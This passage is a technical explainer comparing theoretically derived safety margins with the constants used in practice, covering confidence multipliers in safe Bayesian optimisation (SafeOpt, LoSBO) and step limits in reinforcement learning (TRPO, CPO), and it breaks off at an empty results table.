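# Provable safety margins and the margins used in practice

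## What a provable safety margin consists of

A safety margin is the distance a system keeps between what it allows and the estimated edge of what is unsafe. Such margins appear across machine learning. A program that tunes a robot's controller skips settings it predicts are barely safe. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves a decision rule by trial and error, limits how much the rule can change in one update. A guardrail classifier, which scores requests or answers for harm and triggers a refusal or other intervention, blocks some requests that are probably harmless. In each case, one number, the conservatism parameter, sets the size of the margin. It may be a multiplier, a penalty, a step limit or a threshold.

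Researchers have proved theorems that fix the number for some of these methods, but for many deployed filters nobody ever derived a value. The derived value is the one a theorem requires, given its assumptions. A system that uses it has a guarantee, a proved statement that a failure rate or probability stays below a stated level if those assumptions hold. The value in use is the one the developer sets, by convention, tuning or judgement. The two often differ, usually because the derived value makes the system too slow or too restrictive to be worth running. How much protection is then left depends on which part of the guarantee the developer changed.

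### The parts of a guarantee

The parts of a provable safety margin are easiest to see in safe optimisation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that look for the best setting of a machine or a medical treatment without trying an unsafe one. An unknown function f gives the performance of each setting x, such as a patient's comfort or how well a controller does its job. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least the safety limit h. The algorithm has only noisy measurements of f at the settings it has already tried. From these, a statistical model (a Gaussian process) computes an estimate, μ(x), and a predicted standard deviation, σ(x), for every setting, tried or untried. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the estimate is and grows with distance from past measurements.

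The conservatism parameter here is the confidence multiplier, β, which is the number of predicted standard deviations the algorithm adds to and subtracts from the estimate to form its bounds. In the simplest version of the method, the algorithm may try a setting only if the lower bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), is at least h.

If the limit is 0, the estimate is 1.0 and the predicted standard deviation is 0.4, a multiplier of 2 gives a lower bound of 1.0 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is above the limit, so the algorithm admits the action. A multiplier of 5 gives a lower bound of 1.0 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.0, so the algorithm rejects the same action on the same data. The decision changes at a multiplier of 2.5.

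A developer who insists on 5 can get the action admitted only after the standard deviation falls to 0.2. With plain averaging of independent measurements, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many measurements. The algorithm cannot measure the action itself before admitting it, so it has to measure neighbouring settings that it already counts as safe. Sometimes there are too few of these, and Fiedler and colleagues note that conservative bounds can stop exploration completely.

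So far β is only a dial. What ties it to safety is a theorem of this form:

P[ |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for every setting x and every round t ] ≥ 1 − δ

δ is the probability of failure that the developer accepts in advance. In the setting of Fiedler and colleagues, f is fixed and the probability is over the process that generates the data, chiefly the measurement noise. A δ of 0.01 means that if someone repeated the entire search many times on the same machine, with fresh noise each time, the true function would go outside its bounds, even at one point in one round, in at most one run in a hundred. It does not mean that one action in a hundred may be unsafe.

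The remaining part is the assumptions. This theorem assumes that large noise values are rare enough, that f belongs to a particular class of functions that matches the model, and that the developer knows an upper bound on the norm of f. The norm is a number that measures roughly how large and how jagged the function is. A developer can choose δ freely, but whether the assumptions are true depends on the machine. If one is false, the formula still returns a multiplier and the bounds look just as plausible. Fiedler and colleagues argue for this reason that a safety mechanism should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and judge to be reliable.

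### Samples, errors and averages

Guarantees for classifiers and filters usually depend on an assumption about where examples come from. The standard assumption is that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one distribution, which means that they come from the same fixed source and no draw influences another. The developer chooses a threshold using a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. If the assumption holds, the error rate on that set is a fair estimate of the error rate in later use, and probability theory shows how far apart the two are likely to be.

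In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate alarms for language model output under a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. The calibration and deployment data must still come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, the estimate may be wrong by any amount.

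In safe optimisation, the algorithm chooses each new setting based on earlier results, so the theorems cannot assume that the measurements are independent samples. They assume a condition on the noise instead.

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. Suppose a classifier receives 980 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones, and blocks 49 of the harmless ones and 18 of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%, and its miss rate is 2/20, or 10%. Most of the 67 blocked requests are harmless because harmless requests are so much more common. A stricter threshold on the same scores can lower the miss rate but risks more false positives. A guarantee on one rate does not limit the other, since a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%.

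It also matters whether a guarantee concerns the worst case or the average. An update to a robot's decision rule might leave its behaviour unchanged in 99 situations and change it completely in one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change is then 0.01 and the largest is 1. A limit of 0.05 on the average change would allow this update, even if the one affected situation were the top of a staircase, where the robot could fall. The same limit on the largest change would block it.

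The same distinction applies to the random draw of the calibration set. Schirmer and colleagues compare two ways of choosing a threshold. The first keeps the error rate below its target on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the actual rate can exceed the target for some sets if it is low enough for others. The second keeps the rate below the target in all but a fraction δ of draws. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires a more conservative threshold and, typically, more labelled examples.

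### Why derived values tend to be large

Provable margins are wide partly because a theorem has to cover every case its assumptions allow, including cases the developer will never meet. If errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If nothing is known about the distribution except that its standard deviation is finite, the multiplier that guarantees 95% is 4.47. In the worked example above, the action is allowed with the smaller multiplier and rejected with the larger one. The larger multiplier is necessary under such a weak assumption because, for some distributions, nothing smaller would cover 95% of errors.

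A bound must also hold in many places at once. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Krause and colleagues, 2009) derives a multiplier assuming the unknown function is a random draw from the model. With |D| candidate settings, the multiplier at round t is the square root of 2 ln(|D|t²π²/6δ). The table builds up this multiplier in stages for a failure probability δ of 0.1.

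| What the bounds must cover | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One setting, one round (exact normal figure) | 1.64 |
| One setting, one round (simpler inequality from the proof) | 2.15 |
| 1,000 settings, one round | 4.29 |
| 1,000 settings, all rounds: value at round 1 | 4.41 |
| 1,000 settings, all rounds: value at round 1,000 | 6.86 |

The step from 1.64 to 2.15 is slack, the excess that comes from the method of proof rather than the problem, because the proof uses a simpler bound instead of the exact probability. The later steps are also partly slack because they rely on the union bound, which adds up the failure chances of all settings and rounds as if no two failures ever coincided. On a smooth function, failures often coincide because neighbouring settings have almost the same error.

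Srinivas and colleagues encountered this when they tested their algorithm on random smooth functions with 1,000 settings, 1,000 rounds and a δ of 0.1. The algorithm did better when they divided the quantity under the square root by 5. They added that they had not optimised the constants in their bounds. The division lowers the multiplier to about 2.0 at the first round and 3.1 at the last, close to the constants that engineers now use by habit. This is weak evidence for those constants, because the researchers were testing how efficiently the algorithm found high values and did not count how often the bounds failed.

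The slack can be much larger than this. For a function that is fixed and unknown, rather than randomly drawn, Srinivas and colleagues proved a formula that contains a factor of 300. It gives a multiplier of about 242 in round 10 if δ is 0.1, the norm is at most 2, the noise is at most 1 and the information gain (a measure of how much the measurements so far can reveal about the function) is 2. Chowdhury and Gopalan published another proved formula in 2017, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most common one in current analyses. It gives about 5.3 for the same inputs. A developer who cut the multiplier from 242 to 5.3 before 2017 would have kept the guarantee but could not have known it. If the developer had cut it further, to 2, the newer theorem would not have applied either.

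Part of a derived safety margin is slack, and part covers cases that can occur. Without a better proof, it is hard to tell how much of the margin can safely be cut. Trial and error does not settle this where the safety requirement is strict, because the errors would be the accidents that the margin exists to prevent.

### Five departures from the derived value

The value used in practice differs from the derived value in five ways, and more than one can affect the same system.

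1. A constant replaces a formula. Most practical applications of safe optimisation fix the multiplier at a number such as 2 or 3, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026).
2. A correct formula gets a guessed input. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still takes the norm of the unknown function as known, although Fiedler and colleagues could find no way to derive a bound on it from realistic knowledge in non-trivial cases.
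3. An average replaces a maximum. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a guarantee that depends on the largest change in behaviour over all situations and then limited the average change, which is far easier to compute; *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) makes a similar substitution.
4. The developer tunes the value on the same data that later serve to test it. A threshold that someone picked because it did well on certain examples will do well on them again, whatever it does elsewhere, and this is why Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on held-out examples.
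5. No derivation ever existed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of very likely benign biology questions that the company's classifier blocks anyway, and offers no theorem for how wide that margin should be.

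## The confidence multiplier in safe Bayesian optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation is the best-documented case of a constant replacing a formula, here the one for the confidence multiplier, because researchers have run the same algorithm with both and counted the safety violations. Most of this work builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Fiedler and colleagues report that engineers have since used it or its variants to tune flying robots, set deep brain stimulation and adjust a particle accelerator.

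### From measurements to the next query

SafeOpt starts from a few settings the user knows to be safe. In every round it estimates the unknown function, puts bounds around the estimate, works out which settings are safe, and picks one of them to measure.

The estimate comes from Gaussian-process regression. The user first chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that expresses how closely the values at two settings should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length scale. It equals 1 for identical settings, 0.61 for settings one length scale apart and 0.14 for settings two apart. After some measurements, the estimate and the squared standard deviation at any setting x are:

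μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of measured values, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured setting, and K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured settings. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the user sets in the model.

With a single measurement y, the formulas reduce to μ = ky/(1 + λ) and σ² = 1 − k²/(1 + λ). If y is 1.5 and λ is 0.01, then about half a length scale away, where k is 0.9, the estimate is 1.34 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Two length scales away, the estimate is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.99, almost what it was before any measurement.

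SafeOpt places its bounds β standard deviations on either side of the estimate. For each setting, it keeps the tightest bounds computed so far, so the bounds never widen.

To decide which settings are safe, the original SafeOpt also uses the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on the slope of f. Between two settings a distance d apart, f can change by at most L·d. A new setting x′ therefore joins the safe set if, for some setting x already in the set, the lower bound at x minus L·d(x, x′) is at least the safety limit h. In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues published a variant that drops L and checks only each setting's own lower bound against h. Roboticists widely adopted this simpler version.

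Finally, SafeOpt picks the next query from two groups of safe settings: those that could still turn out to be the best, and those that could enlarge the safe set if the measurement came out high. The algorithm measures the setting with the widest bounds across both groups, adds the result to the data and starts again. No other step checks for safety, so if a lower bound is too high, an accident may be the first sign of the error.

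### The computed multiplier

For the bounds to hold at every setting and in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, this multiplier is sufficient:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

B is an upper bound on the norm of f, and the user has to supply this bound. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. If the noise never exceeds some size, R can be that size. Kₜ is the kernel table after t measurements. The determinant, det, turns this table into one number that grows with more measurements, and grows fastest when they are far apart.

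The formula follows from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, which predates SafeOpt by three years, though Fiedler and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers had rarely used it. They call SafeOpt with this multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt. The equation for the multiplier in their 2024 preprint contains an error. It has 2 ln((1/δ) det(I + K/λ)) under the root, which includes the logarithm of the determinant twice, while the next line of algebra includes it once. The two lines agree only if the first uses the square root of the determinant, and the version above includes that correction. Using the uncorrected equation would make the bounds wider than necessary, which would slow the optimisation but leave the guarantee intact.

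The term B explains most of the gap between derived and customary values. Under a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, a function with norm B can reach the value B at any one setting. Before the first measurement, the estimate is 0 everywhere and the standard deviation is 1, so the bounds contain such a function only if the multiplier is at least B. With B = 10, the multiplier is therefore above 10 for any noise level and any δ the developer accepts. A multiplier of 2 could satisfy the formula only for a norm below 2. Some functions require this part of the margin, so it is not the result of a loose proof.

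In the main experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, the noise never exceeded 0.01, λ was 0.01 and δ was 0.01. With a norm of 10, the formula gives a multiplier of 10.3 before the first measurement and at most 11.0 after twenty. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the multiplier would start at 13.0.

### Constants of 2, 3 and 4

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a derived value for the multiplier. They list a multiplier of 2 in work by Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) and Turchetta and colleagues (2016), 3 in papers by Helwa and colleagues (2019) and Baumann and colleagues (2021), and 4 in a paper by Sukhija and colleagues (2022). By 2022 a constant multiplier had become a default. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez compared several safe algorithms that year in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* They set the multiplier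 to 2 for every algorithm based on Gaussian processes and described most of their settings as the standard ones from the original papers.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) give the clearest defence of a constant multiplier in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. They present GoOSE, an add-on that establishes whether a setting proposed by an ordinary optimisation algorithm is safe before anyone tries it. Their theorem requires a multiplier of B plus a noise term. In their experiments they used 3 in every round, which they argue ensures safety in practice and explores more efficiently than the theorem's value. They credit the 3 to the 2016 paper by Turchetta and colleagues, which Fiedler and colleagues list as using 2.

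The claim about efficiency is hard to dispute, but the claim about safety has less support. Turchetta and colleagues compare how close the algorithms came to the best value, the number of samples they needed, their exploration cost and their computation time, but not how often each multiplier led to an unsafe decision. In the optimisation tests, they also drew the unknown functions at random from the same Gaussian process that the algorithm used as its model. A multiplier of 3 is reasonable for such functions. The formula of Srinivas and colleagues for random draws starts at about 4.4 with 1,000 settings, which is somewhat higher than necessary.

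The theorem in the GoOSE paper covers a different case, in which the function is fixed and the user knows only its norm. A function drawn at random from the model on a grid of n settings has a squared norm of n on average. On the 200-point grid that Turchetta and colleagues used in one dimension, the norm is therefore about 14, and their theorem would require a multiplier above 14 where they used 3. The smaller multiplier can still be right for a typical function from the model, because the theorem's larger one protects against the worst function with that norm.

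Their other test simulated a rover on maps of real Martian terrain, with the steepness of the slope as the safety constraint. They first fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations on each map. Satellite images could supply such data for Mars, but someone tuning a new machine usually has nothing comparable, since every measurement requires running the machine.

### Counting the failures of a constant

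Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds given by a multiplier of 2 without running any optimisation. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a norm of 10, and 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. The regression used the correct kernel and noise variance, so the multiplier was the only incorrect setting. An average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function gave bounds that did not contain the whole function.

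The standard deviation of this count was 3,882, which is larger than the average. If every function had failed at the same rate of 27%, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 45. The largest value possible with this average is about 4,450, and it occurs only if some functions fail on every data set and the rest on none. The observed value is close to this maximum, so a multiplier of 2 must have been nearly always right or nearly always wrong for most of the functions. A developer has one machine and therefore one function, and can learn little about which kind it is from good experience with other machines.

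A function can leave its bounds without causing an accident, for instance where the estimate is too low or where the algorithm never goes, so the second step was to run SafeOpt. The researchers set the safety limit slightly below the function's average value, which made part of the range unsafe, and set the slope limit 10% above the true maximum slope. Starting from random safe settings, they ran the algorithm 10,000 times on one function with a multiplier of 2. In 2,862 of the runs, it tried at least one unsafe setting. With the computed multiplier, the true norm of 10 and a δ of 0.01, none of the 10,000 runs tried one. Lowering the assumed norm to 2.5, which reduces the multiplier by 7.5, led to unsafe settings in 1,338 runs.

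These counts need one qualification, which the appendix of the published paper supplies. The researchers picked this function because it produced many violations. They defend the choice on the ground that the guarantee has to hold for every function that meets the assumptions, so one bad function is enough to refute it. That is correct for the guarantee, but the 29% is not an estimate of how often a multiplier of 2 fails in general. For that, the averages over all 100 functions are more useful:

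| How the multiplier was set | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

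Final performance is the value at the setting the algorithm ranks best after 20 rounds, scaled so that the safety limit is 0% and the function's true maximum is 100%.

The guarantee must hold for each function separately. In the second row, where the norm is wrong, the violation rate for the worst function was more than thirteen times δ, but the average over functions was 0.859%, below the 1% that δ allows. A developer who tested the system by looking only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the guarantee held.

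The valid multiplier (third row) led to no violations in a million runs. The guarantee allows up to 10,000, so the formula is more cautious than necessary for these functions. However, final performance was six percentage points lower than with the constant, and almost a third of the runs made no progress.

Fiedler and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison between the two versions. They accept that constants have worked well in reported applications. But they rule out trial and error as a way to find the constant, and they argue that a developer who borrows one from an earlier project has replaced the strict safety requirement with a general policy of caution.

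Assumptions other than the norm can also fail. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues used a different kernel family (Matérn) and set the model's length scale to four times its true value, which amounts to assuming a much smoother function than the real one. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst function's violation rate cannot be lower than the average. Either way, the worst function had a violation rate of at least 9%, even with the computed multiplier.

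### The norm as an input nobody has

The formula's reliability depends on B, which an engineer has no obvious way to find. Values of f at any finite number of settings give a lower limit on its norm but no upper limit, because f may vary in more complicated ways between those settings. In practice, the values are noisy too. The norm also depends on the kernel, so changing the length scale changes the norm of the same response curve and can make it infinite.

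The norm is far removed from ordinary engineering knowledge. For many kernels, one can split a function into waves and compute the norm as a weighted sum in which fast waves count more. Under the squared exponential kernel, a ripple whose wavelength equals the length scale counts about 19,000 times as much as a very slow wave of the same height and extent. A ripple only 0.001 high therefore contributes as much to the norm as a slow wave 19 high. In the experiments above, this ripple would be a tenth the size of the largest noise, so a handful of measurements would not reveal it. It would barely matter for safety, but it would make a norm bound of 10 false.

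Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a bound on the norm.

Choosing a very large B for safety does not work either. After one measurement in the main experiments, the standard deviation at the measured setting is about 0.1. The computed bounds there are the estimate plus or minus 1.0 with a norm of 10, and plus or minus 2.0 with a norm of 20, although the noise never exceeds 0.01. Unless the measurement is that far above the limit, the algorithm has no new reason to move outwards and has to repeat measurements where it is. With 20 rounds in total, many runs end at this stage. Nobody knows what a typical norm is for, say, a motor controller, so nobody knows which values of B would count as very large.

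Some of that width comes from λ. Setting λ to 0.0001, which matches the actual noise better, raises the multiplier after one measurement from 10.4 to 14.3 but lowers the standard deviation to 0.01, so the bounds shrink to plus or minus 0.14. The theorem covers both choices of λ. Some of the 30% of runs that failed to start may therefore have failed because of the choice of λ and not because of the norm.

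### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues respond by taking the multiplier out of the safety decision altogether. Their algorithm is called LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It needs the slope limit L, which the original SafeOpt required anyway, and a number E that the noise never exceeds. After measuring the value y at a setting x, it adds every setting x′ to the safe set for which:

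y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

If the measured value is 1.0, E is 0.1, L is 3 and the limit is 0, all settings within a distance of 0.3 become safe.

The noise is at most E, so the true value at x is at least y − E. The slope limit means that the true value at x′ is at most L·d(x, x′) lower than at x. So f(x′) is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), which the rule requires to be at least h. The first settings are assumed to be safe, and this argument shows that every later addition is safe too, so the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting.

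This guarantee has no δ, so no run ever fails if the two assumptions are true. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which of the safe settings to measure next. A bad kernel or a multiplier that is much too small can slow the search or send it to uninteresting settings, but cannot make it unsafe. Developers can therefore tune the multiplier as they like, even during a run, which they could not do in SafeOpt.

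On the same kind of test functions, with an exploration multiplier of 2, LoSBO reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. Only 0.018% of its runs did not start. The reason is its smaller margin. At a setting it had just measured, LoSBO subtracted 0.02 from the result, while SafeOpt with the true norm subtracted about 1.0.

LoSBO also had no violations, but this adds no evidence of safety beyond the proof. The researchers computed the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, and they drew the noise from a fixed range. Both assumptions therefore held by construction, and a violation would have meant a programming error. The experiment measures how well the algorithm performs when given a correct slope limit. SafeOpt was given the same slope limit and also the true norm, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

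If the slope limit is wrong, it doesn't give even partial protection. If the true slope in the example above can reach 4 instead of 3, a value as low as 0.9 at the measured setting could fall to 0.9 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.3 at the edge of the supposedly safe region, and the algorithm would still classify the setting at that edge as certainly safe.

Opinions differ on how hard it is to get L right. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or accurate simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Turchetta and colleagues left the slope out of their experiments because it is hard to estimate for an unknown function. Kim and colleagues call a known L a strong assumption. The user cannot freely measure the slope beforehand, because those measurements would also have to be safe. If a machine works well up to some setting and then abruptly becomes unstable, the slope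 there may be very large, or the function may jump, in which case no L exists.

Still, it is better to be unsure about L than about B. For a motor, L limits how much the speed error can change per unit of gain, which an engineer can interpret. The 0.001 ripple that invalidates a norm bound would add less than 0.05 to the slope at the length scale used in the first tests. The effect of choosing a cautious L is also predictable, since doubling L halves the distance the algorithm can move from each measurement. That is tolerable when tuning one setting, but with six it cuts the volume that each measurement certifies as safe to a sixty-fourth.

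The noise bound E is also a problem, because normally distributed noise, which Fiedler and colleagues used in their first tests of SafeOpt, has no maximum. If E is three standard deviations, the chance that noise raises a single measurement by more than E is 0.135%, and the chance that this happens at least once in twenty measurements is about 2.7%. Lowering that to 1% requires an E of about 3.3 standard deviations. The increase is small, but the guarantee then includes a failure probability, δ, again.

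The developer may also want a larger E to avoid false alarms. A setting whose true value is just above the limit can produce a reading below it, which might trigger an emergency stop on a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice the noise bound in their experiments, although the proof needs only the noise bound itself.

LoSBO is not proven to find the best safe setting, and its inventors suspect that it explores badly in some cases, although they found none. Like SafeOpt, it works on a grid of candidate settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A second version, LoS-GP-UCB, keeps the safety rule but replaces the grid with a local search. The researchers ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten dimensions and compared it only with random search.

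### Better bounds, or fewer promises

Other researchers have tried to keep the Gaussian-process bounds and improve their inputs. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data during the search, prove a statistical guarantee for the estimate and extend it to the algorithm's safety. They tested the algorithm on physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a standard balancing task. The norm no longer has to be guessed, but the guarantee still has to assume something about which functions are plausible, because any finite set of measurements is compatible with a larger norm than the estimate.

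*Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) instead reduces the slack by proving a tighter error bound for normally distributed noise, which gives larger safe regions. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, still restrict the search to settings that a Gaussian process marks as safe with high probability, so their method depends on valid bounds as much as SafeOpt does.

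Another response is to accept that some violations will happen and decide how many to allow. Kim and colleagues define a safety budget, the number of unsafe trials after which the search must stop. The budget might be four for a laboratory with five replaceable test kits, but it is zero in the spinal cord experiments on rats that they describe.

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, let the user choose the probability α with which each individual trial must be safe. They assume that the safety function is a random draw from the model, so the multiplier follows directly from the normal distribution. For α = 0.95 the algorithm subtracts 1.64 standard deviations from the estimate, for α = 0.5 it subtracts nothing, and below 0.5 it adds to the estimate and tries settings that are more likely to be unsafe than safe.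 They also prove a limit on the expected total amount by which the trials fall short of the safety threshold.

This is a much weaker guarantee than SafeOpt's. If each trial had exactly the minimum 95% probability of being safe, about five in a hundred would be unsafe. In return, the new algorithm found good settings on test functions with 1,000 dimensions, where SafeOpt could not expand its safe region at all. It also optimised the control of 55 simulated hand muscles.

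Hardware results suggest that many users of SafeOpt-type methods are already in this position, even where their theorems guarantee safety. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned the six control parameters of an electric motor with several safe algorithms, in five runs of 100 trials each. None of the safe algorithms had crossed a threshold on synthetic functions, but on the motor the three that monitored all the constraints recorded 39, 61 and 39 crossings, or about eight or more per run. Measurement noise may account for some of these, but if a guarantee covers a whole run with high probability, most runs should have no real violations.

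Most of the crossings concerned soft limits, such as a motor response that was slower than desired, and none damaged the motor. Based on this, Wang and colleagues advise larger multipliers where trials are cheap and cause little wear. Where an unsafe setting could crash the machine, as with a drone, they advise against relying on the optimiser alone and recommend physical interlocks, emergency shutdowns or a separate safety filter.

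## Step limits and release tests in reinforcement learning

Safe Bayesian optimisation usually tunes a handful of parameters, but reinforcement learning often adjusts thousands at once, and a single bad update can ruin a system that worked well. One protection is a step limit, which restricts how much each update can change the system's decision rule, or policy. Another is a release test, used to decide whether a finished policy may replace the one in use. The step limits that theorems require are so small that developers hardly ever use them, but a release test can keep its guarantee with a realistic amount of data.

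### How far one update may go

In each state, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The system receives a reward after each action, and its return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. When γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

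Before an update, the algorithm has data only from the old policy. It uses this data to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much the expected return rises if the system takes that action once and then goes back to the old policy. The algorithm then adds up the new policy's advantages over the states the old policy visited to get a prediction, L, of the new policy's return. The prediction is slightly wrong because the new policy will visit different states.

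The theorem behind Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, limits this error:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · D_max, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

J is the true expected return and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. D_max is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any state. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical.

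The proof runs the two policies side by side with the same random numbers, so that in any state they choose different actions with probability at most α. L already accounts for the first disagreement, so errors arise only in runs with at least two, and the error grows with α², which is at most D_max. A longer horizon leaves more time for a second disagreement and for its consequences, which is why 1/(1 − γ) appears squared.

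If the algorithm keeps the old policy, the right-hand side equals the old return. An update that maximises the right-hand side therefore never lowers the true return, provided the advantages are exact.

With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600ε. L can rise by at most 200εα, because the weighted visits add up to 100 and each can gain at most 2εα. The penalty therefore exceeds any possible gain once D_max is above about 0.000013. For a motor command drawn from a normal distribution, moving the mean by 0.005 standard deviations reaches that threshold.

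Schulman and colleagues considered such steps prohibitively small. They also found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably, so they replaced it with a fixed limit on the divergence, which they set to 0.01 in all their experiments, from simulated robots to Atari games. The limit applies to the average divergence over states, not the largest. A divergence of 0.01 moves the mean of the motor command by 0.14 standard deviations, 28 times as far as the theorem's step. With the theorem's step size, the 200 updates they used for a walking robot would have become about 5,600, each with a million simulated time steps.

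After this change, the guarantee no longer holds, even in a weaker form. The largest divergence is never below the average, so an update that uses the whole allowance has a D_max of at least 0.01, almost 800 times the value at which the theorem stops guaranteeing any improvement.

The case for 0.01 is therefore empirical. TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation, while a version with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best of several step sizes. Schulman and colleagues could run the version that limits the largest divergence only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task with a six-parameter policy, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO. They report that TRPO tends to improve steadily, but their curves average five runs and they did not count harmful updates. They also report that without a final check on each step, the algorithm occasionally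 took large steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance, which in a simulator wastes only computing time.

*Absolute Policy Optimization*, which aims to improve bad outcomes as well as average ones, also drops its derived coefficients because they would make the steps too small. Its implementation also tunes a quantity that equals exactly 1 in the theorem, because other values gave better results.

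### What a worst-case bound is worth

A falling return is not always a safety problem, so *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) measures safety with a separate cost, such as 1 for every time step in an unsafe area, and sets a limit d on the expected total. Its algorithm, CPO, maximises the return while keeping the predicted cost below d.

They first derived an update that provably keeps the true cost below d at every step of training. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost to cover the prediction error. With γ close to 1 the penalty is steep and the steps become too small, so they removed it and used a fixed step limit κ on the average divergence, as in TRPO. For this version they proved a weaker guarantee:

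J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2κ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²

J_C is the true expected cost. ε_C is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of a single action changes the expected future cost.

The theorem closes part of the gap that TRPO left, because it holds for the average divergence that algorithms limit in practice. A similar bound applies to the return. But the guarantee has changed from steady improvement to a maximum loss, and that maximum is very large. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the cost may exceed its limit by up to 1,400ε_C. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises this to about 5,600ε_C.

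In one of these experiments, a simulated robot collects apples and must avoid eight bombs, with a cost of 1 per bomb and a limit of 0.1. No policy can exceed the limit by more than 7.9, since there are only eight bombs. The bound is tighter than this only if ε_C is below 0.0014, which means that no single choice of action changes the expected number of bombs by more than about 1/700. An action taken next to a bomb could easily change it by more.

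Tightening the step limit lowers the bound slowly because the bound depends on the limit's square root. To reduce the overshoot from 1,400ε_C to ε_C, a developer would have to divide the limit by almost two million. The bound shows that violations shrink as steps shrink, but at a step limit of 0.01 it is too loose to be useful in practice. It also leaves out the error from estimating costs with a finite number of runs.

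Achiam and colleagues knew that their approximations could lead to violations, so they added what they call a factor of safety. A learned model predicts the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and the algorithm adds this chance to the cost. They looked 5 or 20 steps ahead, depending on the task, and in one task multiplied the added term by 0.01. These numbers don't come from a theorem. With this margin, average costs stayed close to the limit, and even without it CPO nearly met the constraint. But CPO limits an expected cost, so many individual episodes can exceed the limit d even when the average does not.

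Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how often episodes exceed a cost limit when at most 2% are allowed to. They compared several algorithms, including CPO and their own method, Canary, in 30 training runs on each of three simulated tasks. CPO received a cost of 1 for every episode over the limit, so its expected cost was the violation rate. The reported violation rates are averages over the second half of training.

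| Task | Violations without constraint | Violations with CPO | Violations with Canary | Reward with CPO | Reward with Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
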